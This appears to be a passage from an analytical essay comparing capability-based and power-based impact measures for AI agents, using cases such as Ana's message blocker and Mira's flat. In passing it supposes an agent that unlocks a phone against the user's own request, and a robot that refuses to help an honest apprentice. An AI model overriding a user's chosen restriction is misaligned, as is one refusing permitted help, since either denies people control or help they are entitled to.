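| Assistance | The person's own | A planner helps someone with early cognitive decline to shop and cook, so that they can go on having guests |
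| Unjustified paternalism | Another's idea of what is good for the person | A relative installs a monitor for an older adult who values privacy more than safety |
| Coercion | Those of whoever makes the threat | Ransomware locks someone's files until they pay |
| Exploitation | Another's material gain | A social media platform profits from holding people's attention when this harms their health |
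| Domination | Whatever the more powerful party wants | Someone who controls a news feed uses it to win support for a movement, whatever the readers value |

In the model, domination includes unjustified paternalism and exploitation. Coercion is often a means to these, and so is deception, for example when the relative hides how much the monitor records.

Overriding someone can also be a form of assistance. Suppose a woman on a subway platform is so absorbed in talking with her friend that she steps onto a train going the wrong way, and her friend pulls her off. London and Heidari think this is justified because her friend knows where she wants to go, she is unaware of a fact that would change her choice, there is no time to tell her, and a tug on the arm is a small burden compared with a trip across town in the wrong direction. Stopping the whole train would be too large a burden to justify.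 They expect such cases to be rare and don't recommend designing AI systems to act paternalistically.

A penalty on lost options can't capture most of these distinctions. The older adult with the monitor, for example, may still be able to go everywhere she went before. Exploitation can enlarge a person's set of options, as when a desperate worker knowingly accepts an unfair wage. London and Heidari rightly classify this as a breach of the minimum condition, but only because they include fair treatment in the basic capability for affiliation.

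### Requests, harms and exchanges

Suppose Ana tends to send messages she regrets when she is drunk, so one afternoon she installs software that will block them until morning. London and Heidari approve of such software because the user starts it herself, to prevent something she can foresee, and it is limited in time and scope. Sending the messages would serve a passing desire and none of her considered goals, so the block meets the life-plan condition. An impact measure that penalized every loss of options equally would penalize the software for doing what she asked.

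How much power Ana has depends on when it is measured. Without the software, she could certainly send a message if that were her goal. Suppose that if her goal were not to send one, she would succeed 60% of the time. Heitzig and Potham's formula, with no discount for delay, then gives her log₂(1 + 0.6²) = 0.44 bits. With the software, she has 1 bit in the afternoon, because she can still decide whether to turn on the block and so can be certain of either result. Once the block is on, she has 0 bits. An agent that computed her power only in the evening would see a loss and might unlock her phone.

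A person's request to lose an option doesn't always make the loss permissible. As Anand, Santos and Smith point out, on one view of the quality of life the right to vote may remain good for people who would rather not have it. Suppose Ana asked an agent to remove her right to vote permanently. If political participation were part of the minimum, the agent would leave her with no life that met it, and the minimum condition makes no exception for consent. That seems right for the permanent loss of a basic right, since she may change her mind when it is too late. An exception does seem warranted for a nun who takes lifelong vows, though she wouldn't need one if the law let her leave, because the option would still be in her set.

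A measure that protects people's options can also protect options to harm others. Parikh observes that teaching someone to pick locks gives that person a new capability but endangers householders. A uniform penalty would be the same whether an agent confiscated a burglar's tools or a plumber's. London and Heidari say that people may pursue only plans that respect others' basic entitlements, which excludes burglary, but their life-plan condition as written makes no exception for harmful plans. If burglary serves one of the burglar's goals better than any other life open to him, taking his tools breaks the condition. A designer would have to remove harmful lives from the set of available lives before applying the condition.

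Heitzig and Potham don't need a list of harmful ways to live, because the harm already counts as a loss of power for the victims. They expect their robot to be very reluctant to give people the means to hurt others, partly because of its aversion to inequality, though they don't analyse this formally. The robot's decision would depend on how it expects each person to behave, so it might teach lockpicking to a locksmith but not to a burglar. It might also refuse to teach an honest apprentice who resembled past burglars in its data.

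The last case is a small loss in exchange for a large benefit. Suppose a housing association moves Mira next door to her sister, to a flat with a slightly smaller studio. Her studio days change from (5, 2) to (4, 6) for pottery and family, and her other lives stay the same. Most people would call this a good exchange, but it breaks the life-plan condition, because no life open to her after the move offers 5 for pottery and at least 2 for family. The condition rules out the exchange because London and Heidari keep goals separate, so that nobody can trade one against another on her behalf. If she lost only the television, the move would meet the condition, although a uniform penalty would still apply.

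The verdict also changes if the housing association offers Mira the new flat instead of imposing it. An offer leaves the old flat among her options, so it breaks neither condition. She can then weigh pottery against family herself, and the agent doesn't need to know how she does it. A penalty on lost options also treats the offer correctly, as long as it compares her options before she decides.

Offers don't resolve cases where one person loses so that another can gain. Parikh thinks that taking $100 from a rich woman and giving it to a poor man is good for society on the whole, since she loses little and he gains a lot. Her loss could meet both conditions, because it would probably leave her best lives intact. But when two people's basic capabilities conflict, London and Heidari don't rank them in their model and leave that question to a theory of justice.

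### Who sets the minimum

Someone has to decide how much health or companionship is enough. London and Heidari let this minimum, θ, vary with a person's characteristics, because some disabilities are so profound that no help would bring the person up to the usual level. They don't let it vary with the person's resources or society. If they did, a designer could argue that Mira's minimum doesn't include going out, because her building has no ramp. Someone must still judge which limits come from the person and which from the surroundings, and people have often wrongly blamed the person.

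Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, recommends choosing capability measures through a participatory and democratic process, which agrees with Sen's preference for public reasoning. Lundgard compares measures partly by whether they respond to differences between people and whether the public can understand and verify them. These criteria can conflict. "Every resident can leave the building without help" is easy to check, but it overlooks someone who can get outside but is too frightened to go. A more sensitive standard would need information about that person's state of mind, which outsiders can't easily verify and which the person may not want an agent to collect.

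An agent that applied the whole model would need to know each person's resources, characteristics and social conditions, all the ways they could use what they have, and their considered values. Heitzig and Potham object that this requires a deep understanding of what things mean to people, and that the list of basic capabilities is hard to compile. London and Heidari warn that anyone acting on another person's behalf will probably often misjudge that person's values. If 200 people use a path, an agent that is right 95% of the time about whether closing it would damage someone's plans will misjudge about ten of them.

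For such reasons London and Heidari warn against putting the model into machine-readable form and automating compliance with it, which they expect to raise significant ethical and technical problems. They offer the model as a shared vocabulary for specialists in AI and in ethics. The model also covers only adults who are competent to decide for themselves, at the time of a particular interaction.

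The life-plan condition, however, requires an agent to know more than the minimum condition does. An agent can meet the minimum condition by finding one adequate life that remains open to the person, but to meet the life-plan condition it has to know everything the person values and check every life that might serve those values. A designer could therefore give an agent a short list of publicly agreed minimums, such as being able to leave home, get food and call for help, and forbid it to push anyone below them. For losses above the minimums, the agent could ask the people affected. The delivery robot could keep off Mira's ramp without knowing what she values, and the housing association could find out about her pottery by asking her.
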